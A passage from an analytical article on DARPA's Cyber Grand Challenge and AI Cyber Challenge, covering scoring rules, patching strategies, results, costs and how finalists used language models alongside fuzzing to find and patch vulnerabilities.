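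The total also depends on the counting method. Avgerinos and colleagues grouped crashes by the chain of function calls that led to them, so one mistake that can be reached by two routes may count as two bugs. Many of the reports were still useful, and Debian's maintainers had adopted 162 fixes by the time of the 2014 paper. But the 28 cents covered only finding a crash, and people still had to decide whether it mattered and repair the program. The comparison with the $145,000 expert is especially weak because that person had broken into the latest versions of three major web browsers, which are far harder targets than most Debian programs.

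### Mayhem against people

After winning the CGC, Mayhem competed against 14 human teams in the capture-the-flag contest at the DEF CON hacker conference. LegitBS had adopted the CGC's format so that the winning machine could take part. Mayhem came last with 72,047 points. The winners, Carnegie Mellon's Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), scored 113,555, and the team just above Mayhem scored 73,368.

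Brumley calls Mayhem's performance competitive and notes that it was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. That is fair, but the gap in hacking skill is hard to judge from the scores because the CGC format also gave teams points for keeping their own programs running.

As PPP's faculty mentor, Brumley had seen both sides prepare and play. Brumley thought people were better at abstraction and at sensing which part of a program deserved attention. They could also invent new kinds of attack, while Mayhem looked only for the kinds of flaw its programmers had specified. Brumley's example is a timing attack, in which a program's response time reveals something about a secret. A machine built to look for memory corruption would never detect such a leak, however many inputs it tried.

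Mayhem's advantages were precision, brute force and the ability to work on large numbers of programs. PPP's players once suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Brumley says Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second because it could track a combination of branches and program states too complicated for a person. This is one anecdote from the head of the company that sells Mayhem, but it fits what constraint solvers are good at.

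Mechanical Phish also competed at DEF CON as an assistant to Shellphish's human team, which finished tenth. It recorded the inputs that players sent to each program while exploring it, and used them as starting points for its own search. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, more than half of the vulnerabilities that the combined team found came from Mechanical Phish building on human input. The players did not need to know where a bug was. By using a program as its author intended, they could pass several checks for exact values and give AFL an input that already reached deep into the code.

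Mechanical Phish was supposed to get similar help during the CGC from captured network traffic, which included the organisers' tests of each program and rivals' attacks. But a bug made it re-download all the recorded traffic every minute, and it fell behind after the first 15 rounds.

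## Why did it often pay not to patch in 2016?

Mechanical Phish exploited more programs than any other machine in the 2016 final, and rivals exploited it on only 12 of the 82 programs, the fewest for any machine. It still came third, with 254,452 points to Mayhem's 270,042 and Xandra's 262,036. Team Shellphish blame their strategy of trying to patch every program. Under the contest's scoring rules, a patch often lost more points than the attacks it prevented would have.

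### The scoring formula

In every round, which lasted at least five minutes, each machine received a score for each active program:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two marks, one for passing the organisers' functional tests and one for running about as fast as the original program and using about as little memory. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the machine's copy of the program in that round and 1 if any rival did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the machine exploited, so exploiting two rivals gave 1.33. The final score was the sum over all programs and rounds.

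A perfect round on one program therefore earned 400 points. A machine that left the program unchanged and attacked nobody got 200, or 100 if a rival broke in. Price and colleagues multiplied the three terms so that nobody could win by excelling at only one. But because the security term never fell below 1, a machine that did nothing still earned points.

Patching took a program offline for a round, during which the machine earned no points for that program and could not attack rivals on it. The victim of a successful attack lost only half of a round's points, so a patch installed before any attack had to prevent two rounds of attacks to make up for the downtime.

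A patch that slowed a program down could also keep lowering a team's score. Team Shellphish knew that 5% extra running time or memory and 20% extra file size carried no penalty, but DARPA kept the penalty for exceeding those limits secret until after the contest. The measurements were also noisy. In each program's first round, before anyone could have patched it, average availability ranged from 0.982 for Mechanical Phish to 0.999 for Jima, the machine of a two-person team from the University of Idaho. If that gap lasted all day, Mechanical Phish lost about 4,000 points to it, more than separated third and fourth place.

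Finally, DARPA gave every rival a copy of the patched program, so a patch could reveal the flaw it was meant to hide.

### When a patch pays

Suppose that n rounds remain, including the one offline, and that rivals have a chance p of exploiting the unpatched program in any given round. Leaving it alone earns 2 with probability 1 − p and 1 with probability p, an average of 2 − p per round. (The factor of 100 and the evaluation term cancel out.) A patch that stops every attack but reduces availability to a earns nothing in the first round and 2a in each of the others. It pays when

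2a(n − 1) > n(2 − p)

or, rearranged, when p is greater than 2 − 2a(n − 1)/n.

| Availability after patching | Lowest p worth patching for, 10 rounds left | Lowest p worth patching for, 30 rounds left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

A patch that halves availability is never worthwhile, even when an attack is certain. With availability at 0.95 and an attack expected every round, a machine should patch if at least three rounds remain.

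This rule assumes that the unpatched program has perfect availability, that p is the same in every round and that the machine's own attacks go equally well whether or not it patches. It leaves out anything rivals learn from the patch. It also leaves out the attacker's gain of up to 33 points from each successful exploit, which is a reason to patch in a contest where only rank matters. The assumption that the patch stops every attack matters most. If the patch stops only half of them, the thresholds at 0.95 rise from 0.29 to about 0.51 with ten rounds left and from 0.16 to 0.30 with thirty.

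DARPA's published score files cover 1,422 combinations of a program and a round. In 259 of these (18%), at least one machine exploited another. Programs stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average. With that average and an availability of 0.95, the threshold is about 0.21, so patching everything would have slightly lowered a machine's score even if every patch had worked.

But the danger varied widely between programs. Price and colleagues report that the machines exploited only 20 of the 82, and the successful attacks work out at about 13 rounds for each of those 20. Patching them early was well worth a round offline, while patching the other 62 could only lose points, but it was difficult to tell the two groups apart.

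### Hardening and repair

A bug-specific patch adds a check, such as a limit on the length of a name, where the machine has found a flaw. Generic hardening leaves the bugs in place but makes a whole class of attacks harder throughout the program, including attacks on flaws the machine hasn't found.

Mechanical Phish relied on hardening in the final. When a program calls a function, it stores the return address on the stack. An attacker who overflows a buffer can overwrite this address and choose which instruction runs next. Mechanical Phish added code that scrambled each stored address with a random number chosen at start-up and unscrambled it just before the function returned. An attacker who didn't know the number could only send the program to an unpredictable address. The program would probably still crash, but an uncontrolled crash was not a valid proof. Mechanical Phish also added code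 that stopped the program from sending out any four consecutive bytes of the secret page, even one at a time.

The scrambling code ran at every function call and slowed the program, so Mechanical Phish left it out where it seemed unnecessary, such as in functions that used no buffer on the stack and in those called by more than five other functions, which were probably standard utilities. DARPA's compiler had left most of the programs unoptimised, so Mechanical Phish could also remove wasteful instructions, and the hardened program often ran as fast as the original.

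Davidson, who helped build Xandra, describes a related defence in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*. Xandra put a one-byte marker at each legitimate return point and made the program check for the marker before returning, except where it could prove that an instruction was safe. Xandra and Mayhem also patched individual flaws. According to Brumley, Mayhem hardened each program, added checks around any bugs it had found, and replayed automatically generated tests to compare candidate patches.

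Price and colleagues had wanted machines to correct the actual flaws, and they meant the overhead penalties to discourage general hardening. The penalties did not work well because the programs were so small that one extra page of memory could be a large proportional increase. The organisers therefore padded every program with a PDF file and code that read through it at start-up, but teams found that they could remove both and use the freed resources for hardening. The downtime penalty also favoured hardening, because one generic patch might cover several unknown bugs, while a machine that repaired bugs one at a time might have to go offline repeatedly. Team Shellphish cited this and a shortage of people as reasons for never finishing their bug-specific patches.

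### Patches in public view

DARPA called the sharing of patched programs consensus evaluation. DARPA meant it to expose superficial patches, such as one that moves everything in memory by a few bytes, and to let rivals look for new bugs that a patch had introduced. Price and colleagues found no case of a machine exploiting a flaw that another team had accidentally introduced.

Some teams introduced flaws on purpose. One put an easy buffer overflow in most of its patched programs. The flawed code could not run on the contest's hardware but seemed to work in common analysis tools, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Mechanical Phish's patches contained an instruction that made QEMU, a widely used emulator, hang. This also froze DARPA's live display of the contest, which relied on QEMU.

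Several teams also added back doors in case a rival installed their patch as its own. Mechanical Phish's back door sent a puzzle with 524,288 possible versions. Its builders had worked out all the answers beforehand, but a rival would not have had time to solve one during an attack. No machine reused a back-doored program in the final.

Mayhem's builders didn't put back doors in its patches because they feared one would go wrong. Tyler, who worked on Mayhem and captained the human team PPP, told Vamosi on *The Hacker Mind Podcast* that when PPP faced Mayhem at DEF CON, PPP's players copied Mayhem's patches, knowing they were safe, and saw other teams do the same.

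### Three patching policies

Team Shellphish considered four policies: never patch, patch when a rival exploits the program, patch after exploiting rivals, or always patch. They thought patching in response to attacks would be best, but attacks were hard to recognise. A crash report from DARPA didn't necessarily mean a successful exploit, and replaying recorded traffic was difficult because the programs behaved in complicated ways.

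According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, the team decided to patch everything only a few hours before the contest began. The team expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs, roughly the share that machines had crashed in the qualifier. At that rate, patching nearly everything would have been sensible. But producing a valid proof in the final was much harder than causing a crash, and the actual figure was 24%. The machine never revised the estimate. Its own record of successful exploits would have been some evidence that the estimate was too high, and a simple formula could have used that record without open-ended reasoning.

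Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 programs and later withdrew 17 of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. A timing bug made it submit some patches more than once, for a total of 107 submissions. Team Shellphish estimated that it lost about 17,000 points just from the rounds in which programs were offline for patching.

One patch also did damage beyond its own program. After Mechanical Phish installed it in round 39, the measured performance of all the machine's other patched programs collapsed, and the machine withdrew those patches too. Mechanical Phish's score fell from 2,792 in that round to 1,048 in the next. Price and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one service used so much processor time that it slowed the others on the same computer, and the machine wrongly attributed the slowdown to their patches.

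Mayhem was far more reluctant to patch. Brumley explains that if a patch added 5% overhead, running the original, vulnerable program might be better unless somebody seemed to be attacking it. Team Shellphish counts only ten programs that Mayhem patched. Davidson ranks Mayhem, the winner, sixth of seven in both security and evaluation but first in availability.

Xandra ranked first in security, second in availability and fourth in evaluation (Nguyen-Tuong, 2018, *Xandra*). Davidson knows of only one program, in one round, where a rival got past its defences. GrammaTech say that when Xandra found an exploit, it did so very quickly, which left more rounds to use it.

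The table combines Team Shellphish's counts of successful attacks on each machine with Davidson's estimate of the points each machine gained or lost by defending itself.

| Machine | Final score | Programs on which rivals exploited it | Rounds of successful attacks, added up over programs | Net points from defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 16 | 160 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 14 | 61 | +1,630 |
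| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 12 | 68 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 15 | 87 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 16 | 104 | −17,197 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 18 | 189 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 17 | 127 | −24,690 |

Only the top two machines gained anything from defence. By Davidson's figures, Xandra gained 15,071 points on programs that rivals exploited and lost 13,441 on programs they never exploited. The loss is equivalent to 67 offline rounds, so Xandra almost certainly patched many programs that were in no danger. This doesn't quite fit Team Shellphish's guess that Xandra patched only after detecting attacks. Mayhem lost only 477 points on programs that rivals never exploited.

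Ordinary software faults distorted some patching policies. Price and colleagues describe an unnamed team whose machine generally waited for an attack before patching, which was close to the ideal policy. But it left patches in place even when they had made a program useless, because the team had made a last-minute decision to remove the code for handling such cases.

### A machine that did nothing

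Based on DARPA's score files, an idle machine would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place and the $750,000 prize. For each program in each round, this calculation gives it 100 points if any machine exploited another through that program and 200 points if none did.

Mayhem provides a partial check on this method because a fault left it idle for about the last 30 rounds. In every round from 71 to 94, its real score exactly matched the score calculated for an idle machine. Mayhem finished 11,542 points ahead of the idle total and built nearly all of that lead between rounds 7 and 26.

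The figure of 258,500 may still be too high. Some exploits may have failed, or never been launched, because every rival had already patched the program, but they might have worked on an idle machine. Team Shellphish doubt that this happened often, given how few programs Mayhem patched. An idle machine would also have raised its rivals' scores by being easy to exploit.

Team Shellphish did their own calculation using a harsher assumption, that once any machine had exploited a program, the idle machine would lose security points on it in every later round. They also calculated how Mechanical Phish would have done under other patching policies.

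| Policy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (what happened) | 254,452 | Third |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | Third |
| Attack but never patch | 267,065 | Second |
| Attack, then patch the programs it had exploited | 271,506 | First |

Under the winning policy, the machine takes its own exploit as a sign that rivals may soon have one too. This policy would have beaten Mayhem by 1,464 points, which is a small margin given that the calculation holds every rival's behaviour fixed. Team Shellphish call these results fantasy and point out that Mayhem might have dominated the contest if it had kept working. The result for never patching, 12,613 points above the real score, is better supported because Davidson's separate estimate of the points Mechanical Phish lost by defending itself is almost the same.

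### Why DARPA scored it this way

Price and colleagues wanted a formula that a computer could apply, that favoured no particular technique, that colluding teams could not exploit and that reflected pressures on real software. The round offline represented the disruption of taking a service down, and the 5% allowance came from an industry standard for security products that companies would readily adopt. Without some penalty for patching, a machine could have kept breaking its rivals' exploits by making trivial changes to its programs every round.

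The 2015 qualifier had rewarded patching much more strongly. The organisers attacked every submitted program, and a patch that stopped none of their attacks scored zero. A successful patch could earn up to 2, and proving a flaw doubled the score. Since a patch only had to prevent crashes, at least one qualifying team made its programs exit wherever they would otherwise have crashed.

Trail of Bits patched 94 of the 131 programs in the qualifier, although its system had found bugs in only 65. It used a generic method that checked every memory access except those it could prove safe, and shut the program down if a check failed. Its patches ranked fourth for security. But eight of the 94 programs no longer worked, another 30 worked only in part, and the patched programs performed worse than those of any other top-ten team.

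Trail of Bits had measured the overhead incorrectly. Its own tests of its slowest method showed a median of 33% extra processor time and 69% extra memory, so its engineers accepted slower speeds to save memory. DARPA measured 76% extra processor time and 28% extra memory. The qualifier's performance score began to fall at 10% overhead and reached zero at 100%. Trail of Bits had expected a score of 106, which would have placed it second, but it got 21.36 and came ninth, when only seven teams could qualify. DARPA had offered two chances to use the official measurements, but the company's patching system wasn't ready in time for either.

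Price and colleagues dropped the organisers' attacks from the final because they expected machines to keep changing their programs, which would probably make attacks written for the originals fail. They later acknowledged that keeping the attacks might have encouraged defence and shown more of what the machines could do. If every unpatched program had counted as exploited, an idle machine would have earned 142,200 points instead of 258,500. They also conceded that the secrecy about overhead, meant to stop teams from gaming the measurements, had led some teams to misjudge the penalties.

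### Calculating a strategy

After the contest, researchers from the Mayhem and Mechanical Phish groups tried to replace such guesses with game theory. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili et al., 2017) models two players. Each may or may not know of a flaw, and neither can tell whether the other does. In each round, a player who knows of the flaw can attack, patch, or keep it for later.

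Both attacking and patching can reveal the flaw. The victim of an attack may copy the exploit and use it against others, which the paper calls ricocheting, and a rival may work out the flaw from a patch. The model therefore uses estimates of how likely each player is to discover the flaw or copy an attack, how fast it can patch its computers, and how long it takes to turn a patch into an exploit. An algorithm then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own.

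In earlier models, at least one player should always attack. Bao and colleagues found cases where both players should disclose the flaw and patch it, and others where a player should patch first, then attack while the rival is still updating its computers. To deter an attack, a player had to be fast at both copying exploits and patching. They also applied their model to the CGC final and concluded that following it would have greatly improved Mechanical Phish's result.

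The model treats finding a flaw and knowing how to exploit it as the same thing, but in the final Mechanical Phish often found flaws without working out how to exploit them. The strategy the model calculates also depends on probabilities that people supply, and Team Shellphish's most damaging error was a misjudged probability.

In the doctoral thesis *Autonomous Computer Security Game*, Bao (2018) went on to study games in which every player is an algorithm. Bao told Carnegie Mellon University that machines could already find and patch bugs automatically, "but we don't have automatic strategy yet".

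## What did the AI Cyber Challenge ask for, and who scored?

In AIxCC, the machines no longer attacked one another's programs, and each worked separately on the same open-source code. A machine that did nothing would have scored zero, though it could have come third in the CGC final. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers weighted each kind of submission by how much it would help a software developer, so a patch was worth three times as much as a proof of a vulnerability.

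### The size of the final

The scored round included 53 challenges, 48 of which were worth points. Those 48 came from 24 open-source projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java, that DARPA chose mainly for their importance to infrastructure and healthcare. The smallest project was libexif, a 16,000-line library that reads the information cameras store in photographs, and the largest was Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines.

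The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in this code, 40 in C and 23 in Java. They wrote most of them by hand and modelled them on past flaws, because a language model might have memorised a real flaw and its fix during training. A few of the 63 were real flaws rather than planted ones, which the organisers had discovered while preparing the contest or which OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for fuzzing open-source projects, had found but not reported. Eight challenges had no planted flaw, so the only discovery a machine could score for there was a zero-day.

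Because the original projects are public, teams could take a shortcut by comparing the challenge code with the original to see what had changed. DARPA warned in its scoring guide that teams would probably be disqualified for this, or for trying to recognise the organisers' coding style.

Each team could spend up to $85,000 on Microsoft's Azure cloud computers and $50,000 on language models. Its system had to divide this money among challenges that arrived in batches, with up to eight running at once, according to *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), Team Atlanta's report on its winning system.

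### Four kinds of work

Sixteen of the final's challenges were full scans, in which a machine had 12 hours to look for flaws anywhere in a project, as a maintainer might before releasing a new version. The other 32 were delta scans, in which the machine received a project and a proposed change and had six hours to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. For example, an old fault counted if a new setting switched on the faulty code, but not if it could already cause a crash before the change.

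Delta scans greatly narrowed the search. The changes that introduced planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, so a system could focus its search even in a project as large as Wireshark.

DARPA also sent the competing systems 13 warnings like those produced by static analysis tools, which examine code without running it and raise many false alarms. The warnings used a standard format called SARIF (Static Analysis Results Interchange Format). A warning might report a buffer overflow at a particular line without giving an input that triggered it. The systems had to classify each warning as correct or incorrect, and eight of the 13 were correct. Each answer needed a written justification, but only the answer affected the score.

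Finally, a machine could submit a bundle linking a proof, a patch and a SARIF report (or any two of them) to the same flaw. A maintainer who receives fifty crashing inputs and thirty patches needs to know which belong together.

### What the organisers supplied

Every scored challenge came with build instructions and at least one harness, in the OSS-Fuzz format. The number of harnesses ranged from one for several projects to 55 for nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic. The build files also specified which sanitizers could be used. Trail of Bits adds that many challenges came with automated functional tests to check that a patch hadn't broken anything.

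People had worked out in advance how to compile each project, where untrusted data enters it and what would count as a failure, so the machines did not have to. DARPA also included five challenges without harnesses, among them one based on OpenSSL, the library that contained Heartbleed. Machines could write their own harnesses for these and submit the results, but this work earned no points and had no separate budget. Zhang and colleagues list generating harnesses and handling arbitrary build systems as steps towards "full autonomy" that a future contest could test.

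### How the points worked

| Submission | Points if correct |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2, falling to 1 at the deadline |
| Patch | 6, falling to 3 |
| Verdict on a SARIF report | 1, falling to 0.5 |
| Bundle | Half the combined points of its proof and patch, plus up to 3 for linking them to a SARIF report |

A bundle with any wrong link lost points instead of gaining them. For a flaw with no SARIF report, a proof, patch and bundle submitted immediately earned 12 points in total, two of them for the proof.

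The value of a proof or patch fell steadily with time. The scoring guide multiplies its points by

0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

so a patch submitted halfway through a challenge earned 75% of six points, or 4.5. For SARIF verdicts, the clock started when DARPA sent the report.

The organisers then multiplied each challenge's total by an accuracy factor of

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones. The values that Zhang and colleagues report fit this formula. At 90% accuracy a machine lost about a hundredth of 1% of its points, at 50% it lost 6% and at 40% it lost 13%.

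Suppose a machine working on a full scan submits a proof after three hours, for 1.75 points, and a working patch after six hours, for 4.5. A bundle linking the two adds half their sum, 3.125, for a total of 9.375. The machine also submits three patches that fix nothing, so only three of its six submissions are accurate. That makes r 0.5 and the factor 0.9375, which lowers the total by 0.59 points to a final score of 8.79.

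The penalty for guessing wrong was small at first. If a system had made no mistakes so far, a speculative patch for a second flaw, submitted halfway through, would have gained 4.5 points if it worked and lost 0.04 if it didn't, so it was worth submitting even with a 1% chance of success. After three failures, the next guess still needed only about an 8% chance. The penalty rose quickly after that, and ten useless patches would have taken away 35% of the score.

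A duplicate proof did not reduce accuracy, but the organisers scored only the last version, which was worth less because it was later. A patch that compiled but failed the functional tests did not reduce accuracy either, since programmers routinely submit a change, see which tests fail and try again. Submitting several working patches for the same flaw did reduce it. The organisers chose the smallest set of patches that fixed everything the machine had fixed, preferring narrow patches to broad ones, and counted the rest as inaccurate.

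The rules also excluded much of the generic hardening that had done well in 2016. DARPA banned what it called "Superman defenses", unrealistic patches that hide a problem. Its example is deleting every instruction that frees memory to "repair" a program that frees the same piece of memory twice.

### What changed after the semifinal

In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw that it had itself proved. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) describes draft rules that already included this requirement. The requirement held back systems that were good at repairing code but poor at finding inputs that crashed it. In the final, a system could submit a patch without proof.

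The final tested patches more strictly than the semifinal. In the semifinal, the organisers checked each patch against a single proof. In the final, a patch had to stop every crashing input that the organisers or any team had produced for that flaw. For example, a patch that rejected only 200-byte names would fail once a rival submitted a crashing input with a 201-byte name. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) says the change encouraged patches that address the root cause instead of filtering out one input.

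This brought back a little of the CGC's rivalry. A strong proof could defeat another team's patch and lower that team's accuracy, as Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out. A weak patch could still survive if nobody found an input that got past it.

The semifinal organisers had also done a lot of engineering work to prepare each project, and OSS-Fuzz's ready-made build files and harnesses reduced that work for the final. The organisers ran the competing systems in a tightly restricted environment in the semifinal, whereas finalists set up their own systems on Azure. A semifinal crash scored only if a sanitizer reported it, while the final accepted any crash the organisers could reproduce.

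The three exhibition rounds before the final had 2, 15 and 30 challenges. According to Zhang and colleagues, the rounds exposed faults in the organisers' systems as well as the teams'.

### The final scores

The official breakdown comes from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that Carney, DARPA's programme manager, presented at the award ceremony. The accuracy column gives each team's r over the whole round, and the penalty is the number of points the team lost to the accuracy factor.

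| Team | Proofs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Accuracy | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | 91% | −0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | 89% | −0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | 44% | −16.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | 54% | −13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 95% | −0.1 | 135.9 |
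| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 89% | −0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 43% | −1.1 | 9.6 |

Theori led Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0 before the penalty, which took 16.3 points from Theori and 0.6 from Trail of Bits. This dropped Theori from second place to third, which paid $1.5 million less. Theori would have stayed second with a penalty under 7.6 points.

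Most of the inaccurate submissions were patches. According to Zhang and colleagues, only 20 of the 63 patches counted for Theori were accurate, and 21 of its 55 proofs failed. Theori submitted the bad patches in bursts on one or two challenges. The organisers calculated accuracy separately for each challenge, so those bursts did not reduce its score on the others. If they had applied an accuracy of 44% to its whole total, Theori would have lost 9.5% of its points instead of 7.2%.

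Theori missed second place because it made so many failed submissions on the same challenges, where each additional failure carried a larger penalty. Attempting patches for flaws it couldn't prove was not necessarily a bad strategy, since the scoring formula made a modest amount of guessing worthwhile.

Team Atlanta scored the most for proofs, patches and bundles, but its lead partly reflects reliability, because several rivals' machines stopped working partway through the round. The score breakdown for 42-b3yond-6ug is also a misleading guide to its ability. By Kim and colleagues' count, it proved 41 flaws, only two fewer than Team Atlanta, but a fault in its patch submission system left it with 14.2 points for patches, and it finished sixth.

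### How many flaws did they find?

According to DARPA, the seven machines together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. At the ceremony, Carney gave the number of planted flaws as 70, which made the success rates 77% for finding and 61% for patching. DARPA later corrected the number to 63, raising the rates to 86% and 68%. Team Atlanta's report still uses 70.

DARPA's announcement also says that the teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", which is a mistake. The 43 patched flaws were 68% of all those planted and 80% of the 54 found. These totals combine the teams' results, and no single system came close to finding 54 flaws.

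In the semifinal, the machines had found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). The large improvement doesn't reflect technical progress alone, because the final used different projects, had looser rules for what counted as a crash, and let machines patch flaws they hadn't proved. The teams also had another year, newer language models and the exhibition rounds.

Sources give different counts of the real flaws found. DARPA announced 18, six in C and 12 in Java, with 11 patches. Carney's breakdown shows that all 11 patches were for Java code and that the machines produced three of them without a proof. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws, in systemd, a program that starts and manages services on Linux. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct zero-days in ten projects, 12 of them patched. This lowers the share patched from 61% to 48%.

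Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the ceremony figures were probably provisional. According to Carney's slides, more information would follow once the flaws had been disclosed to maintainers. The number also depends on how crashes are grouped. DARPA had no list of zero-days to check against, so the organisers had to decide after the round which crashing inputs came from the same flaw. The later count used the full contest database and is probably the better one to use, though grouping the crashes differently could change it again.

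Either figure is encouraging, because OSS-Fuzz already supported these projects. But any new crash triggered through a harness counted, so the totals are weak evidence of how many of the flaws would have been useful to an attacker.

### What did a success cost?

The seven teams spent about $359,000 during the round, only $82,000 of it on language models. Team Atlanta spent $103,300 of its $135,000, compared with $39,600 for Trail of Bits and $31,800 for Theori. Theori scored the most points per dollar, with 6.6 per $1,000 against Team Atlanta's 3.8. But teams got no points for unspent money, so they had no reason to save it if more computing might find another flaw.

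DARPA puts the average cost at $152 per "competition task" and compares this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that human bug hunters can earn in rewards. Carney's slides define a task as a successful proof, patch, SARIF verdict or bundle. At that price, $359,000 would have paid for about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that only about 430 submissions were accurate and not duplicates. DARPA's average therefore probably includes duplicates. Lacrosse's machine alone generated more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

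Dividing the spending by the 430 successes gives about $830 per success. Dividing it by accurate patches alone gives about $3,600 per patch. Both figures count the same flaw several times when several teams found it, and they leave out the cost of building the machines and preparing the challenges.

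## What did language models add to fuzzing?

All seven AIxCC finalists ran many fuzzers in parallel, and most used language models to make the fuzzing more effective. A model could help a fuzzer, for example by writing its starting inputs. It could also pick out suspicious code and write an input to crash it, without waiting for a fuzzer. Zhang and colleagues found that five teams used models in both ways, while 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse got their crashing inputs from fuzzing.

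The five systems differed in how much they relied on models and how much on fuzzers. Before the results came out, Trail of Bits guessed from interviews with its rivals that All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain (Fuzzing Brain for short) got about 90% of its proofs directly from models and used fuzzers as a fallback. Buttercup relied more on fuzzers. Trail of Bits (2025) describes it as adding model-written test cases to libFuzzer and Jazzer, the standard fuzzers for C and Java projects in OSS-Fuzz.

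Models often make mistakes about code, but most of these mistakes do little harm in bug-finding, because the harness runs every input and only a crash or sanitizer report counts as proof of a bug. Team Atlanta explains in *AIxCC Final and Team Atlanta* that parts of Atlantis treated a model's guesses about input formats as hints, which sped up the search when they were right and only slowed it down when they were wrong.

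### Better inputs for the fuzzer

Six teams used language models to produce seeds, the inputs that a fuzzer starts by mutating. In five of them, the model wrote a Python script that generated the seeds. This is easier than writing the seeds directly because many file formats contain lengths and checksums that depend on the rest of the file. A script can calculate these by calling a library function. It can also make random choices, so one request can yield thousands of different files.

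Kim and colleagues report that an agent in Atlantis read the harness, followed its calls into the project's code, inferred the input format and wrote scripts that generated inputs throughout fuzzing. Another agent revised scripts that reached little code or often failed.

Shellphish's system used a language model to write grammars, which are rules for building valid inputs (a grammar might define an SQL query as the word SELECT, some column names, the word FROM and a table name). The model then revised each grammar based on which parts of the program its inputs had not reached. Four teams also gave their fuzzers dictionaries, which are lists of strings to insert whole when mutating inputs, but only Atlantis used a model to create them.

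Even with good seeds, a fuzzer eventually stops reaching new code. Driller called a constraint solver at this point, while four of the 2025 finalists called a language model. Atlantis treated a fuzzer as stuck if it had saved no new input for two minutes. It then asked a model for variations on a recent input, giving it the lines of code that the input had executed and the values of variables in the deepest function the input had reached. RoboDuck's agent looked for large pieces of code that no input had reached. *AI Cyber Challenge and Theori's RoboDuck* (Theori, 2025) reports that this agent often found a way into new code even when the existing seeds had stopped leading to any.

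### Atlantis's hybrid fuzzers

Only Atlantis still combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, as Mayhem and Mechanical Phish had. Team Atlanta based its hybrid fuzzer for C on SymCC, a research tool that compiles the symbolic calculations into the target program, and wrote a new engine for Java. The team had hoped to save time by using existing tools, but SymCC and SWAT, a similar tool for Java, both needed a lot of extra engineering to handle large programs. DECREE had saved the 2016 teams much of this work.

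Atlantis ran several bug-finding systems side by side. Atlantis-Multilang used language models heavily and made as few changes as possible to how projects were compiled. Atlantis-C used models less and relied on fuzzers that needed specially compiled versions of the target. According to the contest logs, Multilang produced 76 proofs that passed the organisers' automatic checks on the C challenges, and Atlantis-C produced 18. On the Java challenges, the specialised Atlantis-Java produced 15 and Multilang produced 8.

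Multilang's lead in the C figures can't be attributed entirely to language models, because Multilang also contained the SymCC-based fuzzer. Atlantis-C also submitted 68 duplicates, compared with one from Multilang, so it may often have found the same flaws slightly later. The logs are incomplete because unstable servers cut some of them short.

### Theori's filter

Theori designed RoboDuck so that it could produce proofs without fuzzing. Its list of suspected bugs came partly from language models, which read the code either one function at a time or several files at once, and partly from Infer, a static analysis tool. Infer reports operations that it cannot prove safe, and about 99.9% of its reports were false alarms. Having an agent investigate a report cost around 50 cents, so checking 10,000 reports would cost about $5,000, and only about ten of them would be real bugs.

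RoboDuck therefore ranked the reports first. It asked a model whether each report was "likely" or "unlikely" to be real, and limited the answer to a single token, the unit of text that a model produces. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and RoboDuck used these probabilities instead of the answer. A report rated "likely" with a probability of 95% would rank above one rated "likely" with a probability of 55%. Because the probabilities varied slightly between runs, RoboDuck repeated the question several times and gave each report a score between 0 and 1.

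Scoring cost about a tenth of a cent per report, and only the top 20% went on to an agent, subject to a spending limit. For 10,000 reports, this comes to $10 for scoring and $1,000 for investigating 2,000 of them, about a fifth of the cost of investigating them all. The saving is only worthwhile if the ranking is good, because a random fifth of the reports would contain, on average, only two of the ten real bugs.

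When a suspected bug passed both stages, another agent tried to write a proof. It started from an input encoder, a Python function that turns meaningful values, such as a username and password, into the bytes the harness expects. RoboDuck tested each encoder separately, using a debugger to check that a value arrived in the right variable, and then reused it for every proof on the same harness. Three models worked on each proof in parallel, and RoboDuck stopped the others once one succeeded.

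### Reaching the code and triggering the fault

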